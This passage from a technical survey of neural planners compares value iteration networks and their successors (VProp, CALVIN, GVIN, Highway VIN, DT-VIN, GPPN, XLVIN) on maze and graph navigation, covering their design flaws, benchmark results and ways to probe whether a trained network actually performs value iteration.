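When there are several goals, the best moves can change because the latent MDP doesn't end at a goal. Suppose one goal is worth 1.5 and two adjacent goals elsewhere are worth 1 each. If the agent is equally close to both sites and the episode ends at the first goal it enters, it should choose the goal worth 1.5. In the latent MDP, with a discount of 0.9, it could step back and forth between the paired goals and earn 1 on every move, for a total approaching 10. At the single goal it could earn 1.5 only on every other move, for a total of 1.5 / 0.19, or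 about 7.9. The standard maze tests have one goal, so they don't expose this fault.

A negative weight at the centre of a VIN's reward kernel could discourage the agent from leaving the goal, because it subtracts the reward of the cell the agent leaves. But the same weight applies at walls, where the reward is negative. Leaving a wall would then give the agent a reward equal to the penalty for entering it, so crossing walls would carry little net penalty.

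### Giving each cell its own transitions

*Value Propagation Networks* repairs both faults by letting a convolutional network compute three numbers for every cell of the map: a reward for entering, r_in, a cost for leaving, r_out, and a propagation factor, p. All three lie between 0 and 1. The update is

new v(s) = the larger of v(s) and the best value of p(s) · v(s′) + r_in(s′) − r_out(s) over the neighbouring cells s′

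The propagation factor is a discount that varies from cell to cell. A factor near 1 lets value pass through the cell, and a factor near 0 blocks it. Setting both r_in and r_out to 1 at the goal ends the episode there. In the corridor with p = 0.9, stepping from the goal back to D is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0 − 1 = −0.1. This is less than the goal's existing value of 0, so the goal stays at 0 and the other cells get their correct values again.

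This module, VProp, can still learn the wrong kind of wall, with a high propagation factor and a large cost for leaving. A second version, MVProp, removes that option by propagating only positive rewards. It starts with v = r and repeats

new v(s) = the larger of v(s) and the best value of r(s) + p(s) · (v(s′) − r(s)) over the neighbouring cells s′

A wall with r = 0 and p = 0 keeps the value 0 whatever lies behind it. An open cell with r = 0 gets p times the value of its best neighbour. The agent moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, so it will choose a detour of any length over a wall as long as the first cell of the detour has a value above zero.

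The modules were trained by reinforcement learning on maps where obstacles filled 30% of the cells, with goals placed further away as training went on. The success rates below are averages over five training runs. The 16×16 maps come from the original VIN test set.

| Map | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

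MVProp also found the shortest paths. VProp's results on the largest maps varied widely between runs, as one would expect if some runs learned blocking and others learned penalties. The VIN's figures partly reflect the difficulty of reinforcement learning. Tamar and colleagues reported 82.5% for a VIN trained with a different reinforcement learning method on their 16×16 maps, and far more with imitation. VProp and MVProp also have less to learn than a VIN, which has to learn its moves, because their designers built in one move to each neighbouring cell that always succeeds.

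Ishida's planner, the Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network (CALVIN), keeps learned moves but adds a separate prediction of where they are possible. For each cell and action, a network estimates the availability A(s, a), between 0 and 1. A shared kernel P̂(s′ − s | a) describes where the action leads when it is available. The Q-value is then

Q(s, a) = (1 − A(s, a)) · R_F + A(s, a) · Σ P̂(s′ − s | a) · [R̂(a, s′ − s) + γ · V(s′)]

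An unavailable action leads to a failure state with reward R_F and no future value. In the detour example, A would be 0 for moving right from the start, so that move would be worth only R_F, and any negative R_F would make the detour better. CALVIN also has an action for declaring the task done. The formula omits γ · V(s′) for this action, so the episode ends there.

With these changes, the share of cells where some collision scored higher than a possible move fell from 24.6% to 1.6%. Ishida and Henriques found that CALVIN reached the target almost every time on fully visible mazes, while a VIN had a low success rate.

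CALVIN, however, needs more than examples of good actions to learn its model. Its training includes two extra terms. The first compares the predicted moves with the displacements in the expert's paths, and the second fits the availability scores to the expert's choices. When Ishida extended the planner to robots that must turn before moving, it failed to learn correct moves without the first term. The availability scores are only indirect evidence of what is possible, because an expert on a shortest path never tries most legal moves.

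Niu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Value Iteration Networks*, went beyond grids. Their generalized VIN (GVIN) plans on a graph, a set of points joined by edges, such as road junctions joined by roads. Its update is

q_a = P_a · (r + γ · v), where the entry of P_a for points i and j is A_ij · K_a(x_i, x_j)

new v = the largest q_a at each point

Here A_ij is the weight of the edge between the two points, or zero if there is none. The learned function K_a depends only on the points' relative position, such as their direction and distance. GVIN shares its kernel across the whole graph, as a VIN does, but the kernel has no effect between points that have no move between them. On irregular graphs the reward only marks the goal, and no penalties are needed. GVIN receives the possible moves as input, whereas CALVIN has to infer them.

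On irregular graphs with 100 points, GVIN reached the goal in 97.3% of tests, while a VIN given the graph as an image reached it in 10.3%. Success also depended heavily on the training signal. Niu and colleagues trained the same GVIN design on graphs of only ten points, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, and tested both networks on 100-point graphs. The network trained by imitation succeeded in 6.7% of tests and the one trained by reinforcement learning in 100%, even though the latter agreed with the expert on fewer individual moves (50.9% against 56.1%). Both networks used the same planning algorithm, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning had learned a model that worked on the larger graphs.

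GVINs trained by reinforcement learning also succeeded in all 1,000 tests on each of two real road maps, Minnesota (2,642 junctions) and New York City (5,069 junctions), using 200 iterations. The routes were slightly longer than optimal, so the learned values were not exact even though every test succeeded.

### How far K iterations can reach

Exact value iteration continues until the values settle, but a VIN stops after K iterations. A kernel that is F cells wide reads (F − 1)/2 cells on each side of its centre, and each iteration extends the reach by the same distance. After K iterations, the Q-values in a cell can depend on rewards at most

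K · (F − 1)/2

cells away in any direction. With F = 3 this is simply K, and with F = 5 it is 2K. In the original grid experiments, the network that computes the reward image reads two cells further on each side, so information from the map itself can travel K + 2 cells.

The formula measures straight-line distance, ignoring walls and counting a diagonal step as one cell, but in a maze correct values spread only along open routes. Any two cells of a 100×100 grid are at most 99 cells apart by this measure, yet the shortest route between them may take 1,800 moves. With F = 3, information about the goal could reach every cell in 99 iterations, but value iteration with one-cell moves would need 1,800 to determine the best move from the far end of such a route.

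Stopping early also matters more than the numerical error suggests. Each exact sweep multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 36 sweeps leave at most 2.3% of the original error. But the correct value of a cell 37 moves from the goal is only 0.9^36, or about 0.023, so a map with this error may contain no information about the right move there. At 1,800 moves, the value would be about 10^(−82), too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. A planner for very long routes therefore needs a discount factor much closer to 1, or no discounting.

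One way to extend a VIN's reach is to plan first on a half-resolution map, as the hierarchical VIN by Tamar and colleagues does. On 28×28 maps, it needed fewer iterations than the ordinary VIN and disagreed with the expert on 5% of moves instead of 11%. It did about as well with 4 iterations as the ordinary VIN did with 10 on 8×8 maps, and about as well with 10 as the ordinary VIN did with 20 on 16×16 maps.

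Planning at a lower resolution loses detail. The test maps had open space between scattered obstacles, but in a maze with corridors one cell wide, halving the resolution would merge corridors with walls, and the coarse planner could easily miss the only route.

### Why more layers stop helping

A larger K extends a VIN's reach without adding parameters, since the weights are shared, but it makes training harder. Training usually unrolls the network into K copies of the planning layer and backpropagates through all of them, which is why papers on deep VINs count iterations as layers. At each copy, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the value weights of the channel with the maximum value.

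If those weights scale the gradient by 0.9 per layer, 300 layers multiply it by about 2 × 10^(−14), leaving almost nothing to learn from. With a factor of 1.1, the result is about 3 × 10^12, and a single update can ruin the weights. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems, which affect all very deep networks. In a VIN, the discount that makes exact value iteration converge also makes gradients vanish. In the corridor, raising the goal's reward by one unit raises the value of a cell d moves away by 0.9^(d − 1), the same factor that shrinks the value itself.

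In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in 25×25 mazes. Their agent could move forward or turn 90 degrees, so turns count towards the path length. The table gives success rates by shortest-path length, including those of a VIN with plain skip connections, which carry values from earlier layers directly to later ones.

| Network | Layers | 1–60 moves | 60–130 moves | 130–230 moves |
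|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| VIN | 150 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| VIN with skip connections | 60 | 97.9% | 63.0% | 17.5% |
| VIN with skip connections | 300 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

A 150-layer VIN failed even on the short paths that a 30-layer VIN solved almost perfectly. Extra sweeps of exact value iteration would not have made those answers worse, so the failure came from training. Wang and colleagues also counted how often each action channel had the highest value. In the 300-layer VIN, the same channel had it essentially every time, so taking the maximum over actions was in effect the same as always using that channel.

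### Highway VINs

The Highway VIN groups its layers into blocks. Each block starts with an ordinary value iteration step and then applies several more backups. During training, each cell in these later backups follows a randomly chosen action channel instead of the best one, which sends values and gradients along routes that taking the maximum would have excluded.

A random action usually gives a poor estimate, so a filter compares each result with the one from the ordinary step and keeps the larger. Finally, the block averages the results from its different depths, giving higher values more weight. This average creates shortcuts that let gradients skip most of the block. The 300-layer network has 30 of these ten-layer blocks.

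The Highway VIN is based on a variant of value iteration that, with the filter, provably converges to the optimal values whichever actions the extra backups follow. Removing the filter considerably reduced the network's success. After training, the network takes the maximum in every layer, so it again resembles value iteration, although it still averages over depths. It adds hardly any parameters, but training with 300 layers took 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.1 for a VIN of the same depth.

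### Five thousand layers

In their work on 5,000-layer planners, Wang and colleagues argued that depth was only half of the problem, because a deeper VIN still has the same kernel in every cell. Their Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN) computes a separate kernel for each cell from the three-by-three patch of the maze around it:

new V̄(s) = the largest value of Σ T(s, a, s′ − s) · [R̄(s′) + V̄(s′)] over all channels a

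A wall can now change the transitions. One convolutional layer produces all the kernels and needs only 324 weights, compared with 36 for a single shared kernel with the same four channels. The same weights T apply to rewards and values, which removes the mismatch that Ishida criticised. A softmax makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one for each action, like transition probabilities. Each backup then takes a weighted average of its inputs, so it cannot amplify differences between value maps. Without the softmax, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.

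DT-VIN also changes the training signal. An ordinary VIN learns only from the move it chooses after the last layer. If the shortest path in a training maze has l moves, DT-VIN also learns from the moves it would choose after layer l and at regular intervals after that. For short paths, some gradients therefore pass through only a few layers. The added signal also trains the network to keep a correct answer once it has one, as exact value iteration does. Applying this signal to every layer, including those too early to have computed the answer, gave worse results than training on the last layer alone.

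In the mazes in the next table, the agent can move in any of four directions without turning first, so path lengths cannot be compared with those in the Highway VIN tests. Each figure is for the depth at which that network did best.

| Maze | Shortest path | VIN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35 | 1–100 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35×35 | 100–200 | 0% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35×35 | 200–300 | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
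| 100×100 | 1–600 | 45.1% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100×100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

DT-VIN used 600 layers on the smaller mazes and 5,000 on the larger ones. Wang and colleagues also tried the VIN and the Highway VIN with 5,000 layers on the larger mazes, but both did best with 600. DT-VIN's routes were nearly always the shortest possible, while the Highway VIN often reached the goal by a longer route.

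Both repairs contributed to DT-VIN's performance. On 35×35 mazes, it did much worse with a single shared kernel, and it solved the longest paths less often with fewer layers. DT-VIN is closer to exact value iteration than the original VIN, but its training requires the length of the shortest path in every example. Its update also has no discount factor, and with weights that sum to one, values can keep growing if the latent agent can collect a reward repeatedly.

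### Training at the fixed point

Implicit differentiation offers another way around the unrolled layers. Instead of tracing the gradient back through every iteration, it uses only the values at which the iteration settles. These satisfy V = f(V, θ), where f is one planning step and θ stands for the network's weights. Differentiating both sides and solving for the change in V gives

dV/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂V)^(−1) · ∂f/∂θ

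where I is the identity matrix. In the corridor without a terminal state, D's value satisfies V = r + 0.81 · V, where r is the goal's reward. The formula gives a gradient of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Unrolling the iterations would build up the same number as the sum 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² and so on, and would have to keep every intermediate map in memory.

Implicit differentiation therefore makes training memory independent of the number of iterations. The network still has to run until its values converge, and a distant goal still has a weak influence. In the ordinary corridor, the gradient of A's value with respect to the goal's reward is 0.729 with either method.

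The formula also requires a fixed point, which neither a VIN's weights nor its training guarantees. If the corridor has no terminal state and no discount, the equation for D becomes V = r + V, which has no solution unless the reward r is zero.

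## Replacing the maximum with gates and wider memory

Highway VINs and DT-VINs repair the VIN while staying close to value iteration. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network that plans in mazes needs the structure of value iteration at all, and replaced the VIN's central step with a standard recurrent unit. In the resulting gated path planning network (GPPN), the designers still specify how information moves across the grid, but the network learns what information to pass.

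### A VIN as a recurrent network

A basic recurrent network updates its state by the rule

new state = f(W · input + U · old state)

where W and U are learned weights and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Lee and colleagues observed that the VIN update already has this form. For a cell s it is

new V̄(s) = the largest value of W_R(a) · R̄[s] + W_V(a) · V̄[s] over all channels a

Here R̄[s] is the three-by-three block of the reward image centred on s, and V̄[s] is the same block of the value map. This is the earlier VIN equation with its terms regrouped. The reward image is the input, the value map is the state, and the maximum takes the place of f.

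The VIN is an unusual recurrent network because each cell's state is a single number, while recurrent networks commonly use hundreds. It also takes the maximum over its channels, whereas most networks apply a smooth function to each number separately. Finally, it has no gates. Recurrent networks without gates are hard to train because their gradients tend to vanish or explode, and Lee and colleagues suspected that this also caused the VIN's training problems.

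### The gated update

A GPPN uses the LSTM update instead:

new h(s), new c(s) = LSTM(W_R · R̄[s] + W_h · h[s], c(s))

The vector c(s) is the cell's protected memory, and h(s) is the part of it that the output gate exposes to the rest of the network. The square brackets now refer to a block F cells wide. After K iterations, a final layer turns h(s) into a score for each move.

In the GPPN, as in the VIN, each cell reads only its neighbourhood, all cells use the same weights, and the network repeats the same step. The GPPN drops the maximum, the single value per cell and the action channels. No part of the network has to represent a reward, a value or the Q-value of a move.

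The version that Lee and colleagues tested differs from this formula in two ways. It receives the map only at the start, because supplying it at every iteration did not help much, so each cell has to store whether it is a wall. The convolution also reduces the neighbourhood to a single number, which enters the LSTM together with the cell's own previous output. With 150 numbers in h(s) and a three-by-three kernel, that number is a weighted sum of 1,350 others. A cell therefore has a large memory but receives very little information about its surroundings in each iteration. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in test results between this version and a standard ConvLSTM update.

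Even so, such a network could plan without computing values. Suppose every open cell has a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when a wave from the goal reaches it. The kernel multiplies the flags of the cells above, below, left and right by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and adds the results. A sum of 4 means the wave has reached only the cell on the left. The current cell sets its own flag, stores "left" as its move and closes its input gate so that later arrivals cannot overwrite the move. Wall cells keep their flags at 0. After enough iterations of this breadth-first search, every open cell connected to the goal stores a correct move, but none stores a value or even a distance. The design of GPPNs allows this, but nobody has shown that they work this way.

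### Results on small mazes

Lee and colleagues compared the two networks on 15×15 mazes. They built each maze with a depth-first search and then removed walls at random, at a rate that varied by maze, so some mazes were tight and others almost open. Depending on the movement rule, the agent could move in four directions, move in eight directions, or move forward and turn by 90 degrees. Under the turning rule, the goal included the direction the agent had to face.

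For every maze, the networks learned the correct move from all positions at once. The main score was the share of positions from which the network's moves followed a shortest path to the goal. Lee and colleagues tried five iteration counts, from 5 to 30, and five kernel sizes, from 3 to 11. The table gives each network's score at its best setting.

| Training mazes | Four-way: VIN | Four-way: GPPN | Eight-way: VIN | Eight-way: GPPN | Turning: VIN | Turning: GPPN |
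|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The GPPN did better in every comparison. With four-way and eight-way moves, the VIN trailed by the most when it had the fewest training mazes, although Lee and colleagues had expected its built-in structure to help most when data were scarce. The gap was much smaller under the turning rule, and they could not explain why, even after a preliminary look at the VIN's weights and rewards.

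The next table shows how the scores depended on K and F, for four-way moves and 25,000 training mazes.

| K | VIN, F = 3 | VIN, F = 5 | VIN, F = 11 | GPPN, F = 3 | GPPN, F = 5 | GPPN, F = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 79.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 91.2% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| 15 | 91.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 93.9% | 85.5% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
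| 30 | 71.2% | 92.8% | 86.4% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The GPPN's score rose as either the number of iterations K or the kernel size F grew, until it levelled off near 99%. The VIN was less predictable, and with a three-by-three kernel its score fell from 93.4% at 20 iterations to 71.2% at 30. The VIN did worst under the turning rule when K and F were both large. With F = 11, its score under that rule fell from 87.9% at 5 iterations to 22.3% at 20, and at 30 iterations training diverged for both F = 9 and F = 11. No GPPN diverged in this sweep.

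Training was also steadier with gates under four-way moves, but not under the turning rule. Over three runs with four-way moves and 100,000 mazes, the standard deviation of the validation score was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points for the VIN, depending on K, and at most 0.1 for the GPPN. In a separate set of seven runs under the turning rule, the VIN's scores varied less than the GPPN's (0.1 against 0.9 points). The GPPN learned faster under all three rules. With eight-way moves, for example, it reached 95% after 5 passes through the training data, and the VIN after 23.

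The results were similar on 28×28 mazes, where the GPPN scored 98.3% with four-way moves and the VIN 93.0%.

Lee and colleagues also built mazes in the video game Doom. The networks received first-person images instead of a map, with four directions shown from every position, or 900 images for each 15×15 maze. An image-processing network learned to reconstruct the map, and the planner used the reconstruction. With four-way moves, the GPPN found shortest paths from 94.1% of positions in new mazes and the VIN from 79.0%. Lee and colleagues attributed the gap partly to overfitting, because the VIN's reconstructions were less accurate on new mazes. But the VIN found shortest paths from only 82.3% of positions in its training mazes, where the reconstructed maps were 99.9% accurate, so much of its difficulty must have been in planning.

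### Why fewer iterations can be enough

By the reach formula given earlier, each iteration carries information five cells in every direction with F = 11, but only one cell with F = 3. Crossing a 15×15 maze therefore takes three iterations with the larger kernel and fourteen with the smaller one. This is why the GPPN's score after five iterations rose from 66.2% with F = 3 to 93.0% with F = 11.

Reach does not account for walls, and exact value iteration with one-cell moves still needs one sweep per move along the route. A network with a large kernel can use fewer iterations. For example, it might learn to recognise an open corridor five cells long and carry information from one end to the other in one iteration instead of five.

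In an appendix to *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee and colleagues report that value iteration with correct transitions, apparently run for 20 sweeps, found shortest paths from 94.2% of positions with four-way moves. Unlimited sweeps would have solved every position, so the rest were presumably more than 20 moves from the goal. A GPPN with 20 iterations and F = 11 averaged 98.9%, so it must have solved many positions that 20 sweeps could not reach. Its iterations therefore cannot have corresponded one-to-one to sweeps of ordinary value iteration.

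A planner with large kernels could still run value iteration, using moves several cells long. Ungated networks can also use shortcuts. With five iterations, the VIN improved from 55.6% to 87.7% when the kernel size F increased from 3 to 5. The gates mainly made large kernels trainable.

Even a VIN with a three-by-three kernel can solve more positions than value iteration on the real problem with the same number of iterations. Under the turning rule, 20 sweeps of value iteration solved 85.1% of positions, while a VIN with 20 iterations averaged 97.8%. A likely reason is that the VIN's grid has one state per cell and doesn't record which way the agent faces. Value can then spread around a corner without using an iteration for the turn, and the final layer can determine when to turn.

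### Is the structure of value iteration unnecessary?

Lee and colleagues concluded that a planner can perform well without the VIN's inductive bias, the assumptions its design imposes on what it can learn. Their experiments support this for small mazes with plentiful training data, but are much weaker evidence that the structure of value iteration is unhelpful in general.

One reason is the amount of supervision. A 15×15 maze has up to 225 positions, and the networks learned from the correct move at every one, so even the smallest training set contained up to 2.25 million labelled positions under the four-way rule. Tamar and colleagues had used seven paths on each of 5,000 maps. Lee and colleagues gave both networks the same labels, so their comparison was fair in this respect, but built-in assumptions matter less when the labels give the correct move almost everywhere.

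Ishida and Henriques trained planners on a single route in each of 4,000 mazes, also 15×15. The VIN reached the target in 75.6% of tests, the GPPN in 91.3% and CALVIN, which follows value iteration more strictly than a VIN does, in 99.0%. The GPPN's results varied by about eight points between runs, so CALVIN's lead over it on these mazes is uncertain. The lead was much clearer when the agent had to explore a maze it could see only in part. With extra weight on training moves near the target, CALVIN succeeded in 92.2% of these tests and the GPPN in about 11%. CALVIN's additional training terms probably contributed to this result, but its success makes it hard to argue that the structure of value iteration is a handicap.

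The GPPN's size may explain part of its lead over the VIN. Ishida attributes the GPPN's high score to the greater capacity of the LSTM and the VIN's low score to badly learned values. Lee and colleagues tried to match their sizes by giving the VIN a hidden dimension of 600 and the GPPN one of 150, but the match was rough. Even if all 600 were action channels, the VIN's planning layer would have 10,800 weights at F = 3, while the connections from a GPPN cell's previous output to its gates and candidate values alone require 4 × 150 × 150 = 90,000.

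Lee and colleagues themselves raise a more important rival explanation, that training is difficult. Gradient descent may rarely find the right algorithm even when a design can represent it. They demonstrated this with a Hyper-VIN, which uses the map to compute separate transition weights for each cell. It can represent correct value iteration, including walls, but with four-way moves it averaged only 75.1%, less than the ordinary VIN, and its results varied widely between runs.

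Six years later, Wang and colleagues used the same basic idea in the DT-VIN. It solved nearly all of its mazes but failed without the softmax on its transition weights. This suggests that unstable training caused the Hyper-VIN's poor results and may have caused some of the ordinary VIN's.

The GPPN has a weakness on long routes that was not visible in the original scores. Twenty sweeps of value iteration solved 94.2% of the positions with four-way moves, so most of those positions were close to the goal. Wang and colleagues, in their work on Highway VINs, repeated the experiment on 25×25 mazes with the turning rule and sorted the results by shortest-path length.

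| GPPN layers | 1–60 moves | 60–130 moves | 130–230 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| 150 | 98.5% | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.02% |

As Lee and colleagues intended, the gates allowed the GPPN to be trained at depths where the VIN failed on every route. But the extra layers did not help it plan further ahead. On routes of 60 to 130 moves, even a 30-layer VIN did better, with a success rate of 49.3%. Training the GPPN at 300 layers also took 103 gigabytes of memory, about seven times as much as the Highway VIN.

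Wang and colleagues found an even sharper drop on 35×35 mazes. The GPPN succeeded on 95.7% of routes of up to 100 moves, a higher rate than the Highway VIN's, but on only 0.39% of routes between 100 and 200 moves. The DT-VIN, trained with path lengths, solved almost all of these longer routes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the GPPN's weaker planning bias leads it to learn patterns that work for short routes. The training data make this more likely, because using every position as a starting point produces many more short routes than long ones. But the data cannot be the whole explanation, since the Highway VIN learned to solve long routes in the same experimental set-up. Alternatively, the GPPN might have learned a sound procedure whose small errors build up over many iterations. These explanations predict similar success rates, so choosing between them requires examining the network's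 internal computation.

### What is known about a GPPN's internals

Lee and colleagues wondered whether planners like theirs computed values or "simply acted like recurrent networks", but they did not examine the GPPN's memory. Ishida and Henriques plotted the output scores of a GPPN and found them hard to interpret. But their example is weak evidence about successful planning, because the agent was in a partly visible maze and kept returning to the same dead end.

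No published study appears to have trained probes on a GPPN's memory or traced the computation through its weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traced the computation through the weights of a freely trained RNN agent that plays Sokoban, so a method for doing this exists.

Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) showed in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* that a gated network can settle to a stable answer, as value iteration does. They replaced the LSTM with a simpler gated unit and trained the network at its fixed point. They also had to supply the map at every iteration, because a map supplied only at the start cannot affect the result if the network settles to the same state from any starting point.

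In mazes seen through first-person images, this version succeeded in 98.9% of tests, while the same gated design trained through all its layers averaged 81.8% and varied widely between runs. Zhao and colleagues measured stability and success but did not test whether the settled state contained values. Settling alone does not show that it did, because breadth-first search also settles once it has an answer for every cell.

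High accuracy is not enough to show that a network has learned a particular algorithm. *MINAR* (2026) examined a small graph network trained to compute shortest distances. Its target was the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which repeatedly sets each point's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge. This is value iteration with costs instead of rewards. The study recovered a circuit for the algorithm inside the network, but the circuit's parameters generalized later in training than the full model did, so for a time the network's good results apparently depended on something besides that circuit. The network also had a built-in minimum, so finding the algorithm there is little evidence of whether a GPPN would learn it without one.

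### A planner that learns value iteration first

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) presents the executed latent value iteration network (XLVIN), which also replaces the VIN's single value with a vector but includes a component that first learns to imitate value iteration.

They wanted to avoid what they call an algorithmic bottleneck. Some planners use a neural network to predict rewards and values, then apply an exact planning rule to these numbers. Suppose one branch is worth 0.9 and another 0.7, but the network was trained on few examples and predicts 0.6 for the better branch. The planning rule will choose the worse branch, and repeating it will not correct the mistake, because the rule has no other information about either branch. A vector can carry more information than a single number, and later layers may learn to use the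 rest of the vector when one part is misleading.

The XLVIN works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into a vector.
2. A transition network predicts how each action would change the vector. Repeating this produces a tree of imagined future states.
3. An executor updates every vector in the tree from those of its neighbours, K times.
4. A final network chooses an action from the current state's original and updated vectors.

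The executor comes from *Graph neural induction of value iteration* (Deac, Bacon and Tang, 2020), which trained a graph network on the intermediate steps of value iteration. For the XLVIN, the training problems were mostly random MDPs with 20 states and 8 actions. The network learned to predict the values after each sweep from those after the previous one. It had an input layer that turned values into vectors, a middle part that performed the update, and an output layer that turned vectors back into values. Deac, Veličković and colleagues kept only the middle part and froze its weights, so the encoder had to learn, by reinforcement learning, to produce vectors that this part could use.

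Two other agents serve as baselines for the XLVIN on control tasks with very little training data. One uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method, and has no planning component. The other, ATreeC, a relative of the tree-search agent TreeQN, plans with predicted scalar values. Higher scores are better, and the XLVIN figures are for an executor trained on random MDPs.

| Task | Training episodes | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
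|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 100 | −500 | −500 | −353.1 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 100 | −200 | −200 | −185.6 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

The highest possible score on CartPole is 200, and the lowest possible scores on Acrobot and MountainCar are −500 and −200. The XLVIN was also ahead of ATreeC during the first half of training on four Atari games. Since ATreeC differed from it only in the planning step, these results fit the bottleneck argument. However, the tree grows exponentially with the planning depth K, and the agents looked only one to three steps ahead. On mazes, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* describes the XLVIN only as competitive with VINs and GPPNs.

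Deac and colleagues tested whether values remained readable inside the planner, which the work on GPPNs did not do. They computed the correct value of every position in unfamiliar 8×8 mazes, then fitted a linear formula to predict it from the XLVIN's vectors. The formula explained about 85% of the variation in values (R² of about 0.85) using the encoder's vectors, and nearly all of it (R² close to 1) after the executor had updated them.

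The executor therefore made the correct values easier to read, as expected if it performed something like value iteration. But much of the information was there before the executor ran. It took only four steps in this test, while the training mazes included routes of at least nine moves, so it could not have carried information from the most distant goals by itself. The encoder received the whole maze as input and had apparently learned much about distances. After training on nine-move routes, its vectors were arranged roughly by distance from the goal.

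The test also covers only the final values, so it does not show whether the vectors passed through the intermediate values of successive sweeps. It does not show whether the agent used the decoded values to choose its moves, either. Testing this would require changing the value information inside the network and observing whether the moves changed accordingly.

Deac and colleagues tested the bottleneck argument separately by adding random noise to the scalars used by exact value iteration and to the vectors used by the executor. Exact value iteration chose better actions without noise, but the executor soon did better as the noise increased. This supports their claim that vectors are more robust, although the comparison may favour vectors. Independent errors in many numbers partly cancel when a network combines them, whereas a poorly trained encoder's errors could be correlated and so cancel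 less.

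## What built-in value iteration would look like to an observer

Suppose a researcher has a trained maze network whose design gives no clue to its method. The network updates a grid of activations many times and then outputs a move. If it runs value iteration, certain patterns should appear along the way. These are signatures of the algorithm, meaning patterns in activations, weights or behaviour that it predicts. The difficulty is that other procedures produce many of the same patterns. Four of them matter most in mazes:

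- Breadth-first search gives each cell a permanent distance when the wave from the goal arrives.
- A reachability flood marks the goal, then every open cell next to a marked cell, and stores no distances.
- Dead-end filling closes every open cell with only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats. In a maze without loops, only the route stays open.
- Growing reach is a side effect of stacked convolutions. Each iteration widens the area that can influence a cell, even if the weights are random.

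Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found a trained network whose output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes.

### Ordered values and a moving front

With a single goal worth 1, value iteration gives a cell d moves from it the value γ^(d − 1). An observer should therefore be able to decode one number per cell, which should fall with distance from the goal along open routes. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations.

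Breadth-first search orders the cells the same way as value iteration, and even a close numerical fit may not distinguish the two. At γ = 0.9, with equal numbers of cells at each distance from 1 to 10, a straight line in d accounts for about 98% of the variation in the values, so a linear probe that seems to recover values almost perfectly could be decoding distances instead. The two are easier to tell apart on longer routes, because the straight line accounts for only about 72% of the variation when distances run from 1 to 50.

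Value iteration and breadth-first search are easier to tell apart when goals have unequal rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal worth 1 that is three moves away has a discounted value of 0.81, and a goal worth 2 that is seven moves away has a discounted value of 1.06. Value iteration therefore leads to the distant goal, while breadth-first search leads to the near one. The test is fair only if the network was trained with goals of different worth.

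Values should also appear near the goal first and spread outward. With three-by-three kernels and one convolution per iteration, a cell d moves from the goal gets its value in iteration d. Larger kernels or several convolutions per iteration can make values spread faster, but there is still a fixed maximum speed. An observer can look for this spread by running the network twice with the goal in different places and noting when each cell's activations begin to differ between the runs.

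Growing reach also produces a front in this test, but that front passes through walls. In the earlier example of a detour around a wall, the start is two columns from the goal but four moves away. Information about the goal can reach the start in the second iteration, while the correct value arrives in the fourth. In open space, if the agent can move only up, down, left or right, a cell three rows and three columns from the goal comes within reach after three iterations but gets its value after six.

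The observer has to track each state's value, however, which is the maximum over its Q-values, rather than the individual Q-values. In the detour example, the start's Q-value for moving into the wall rose in the second iteration, but the maximum did not change, so the start's value stayed at 0 until the fourth. A test that pooled all activations would report a leak through the wall even though the planner was working as designed.

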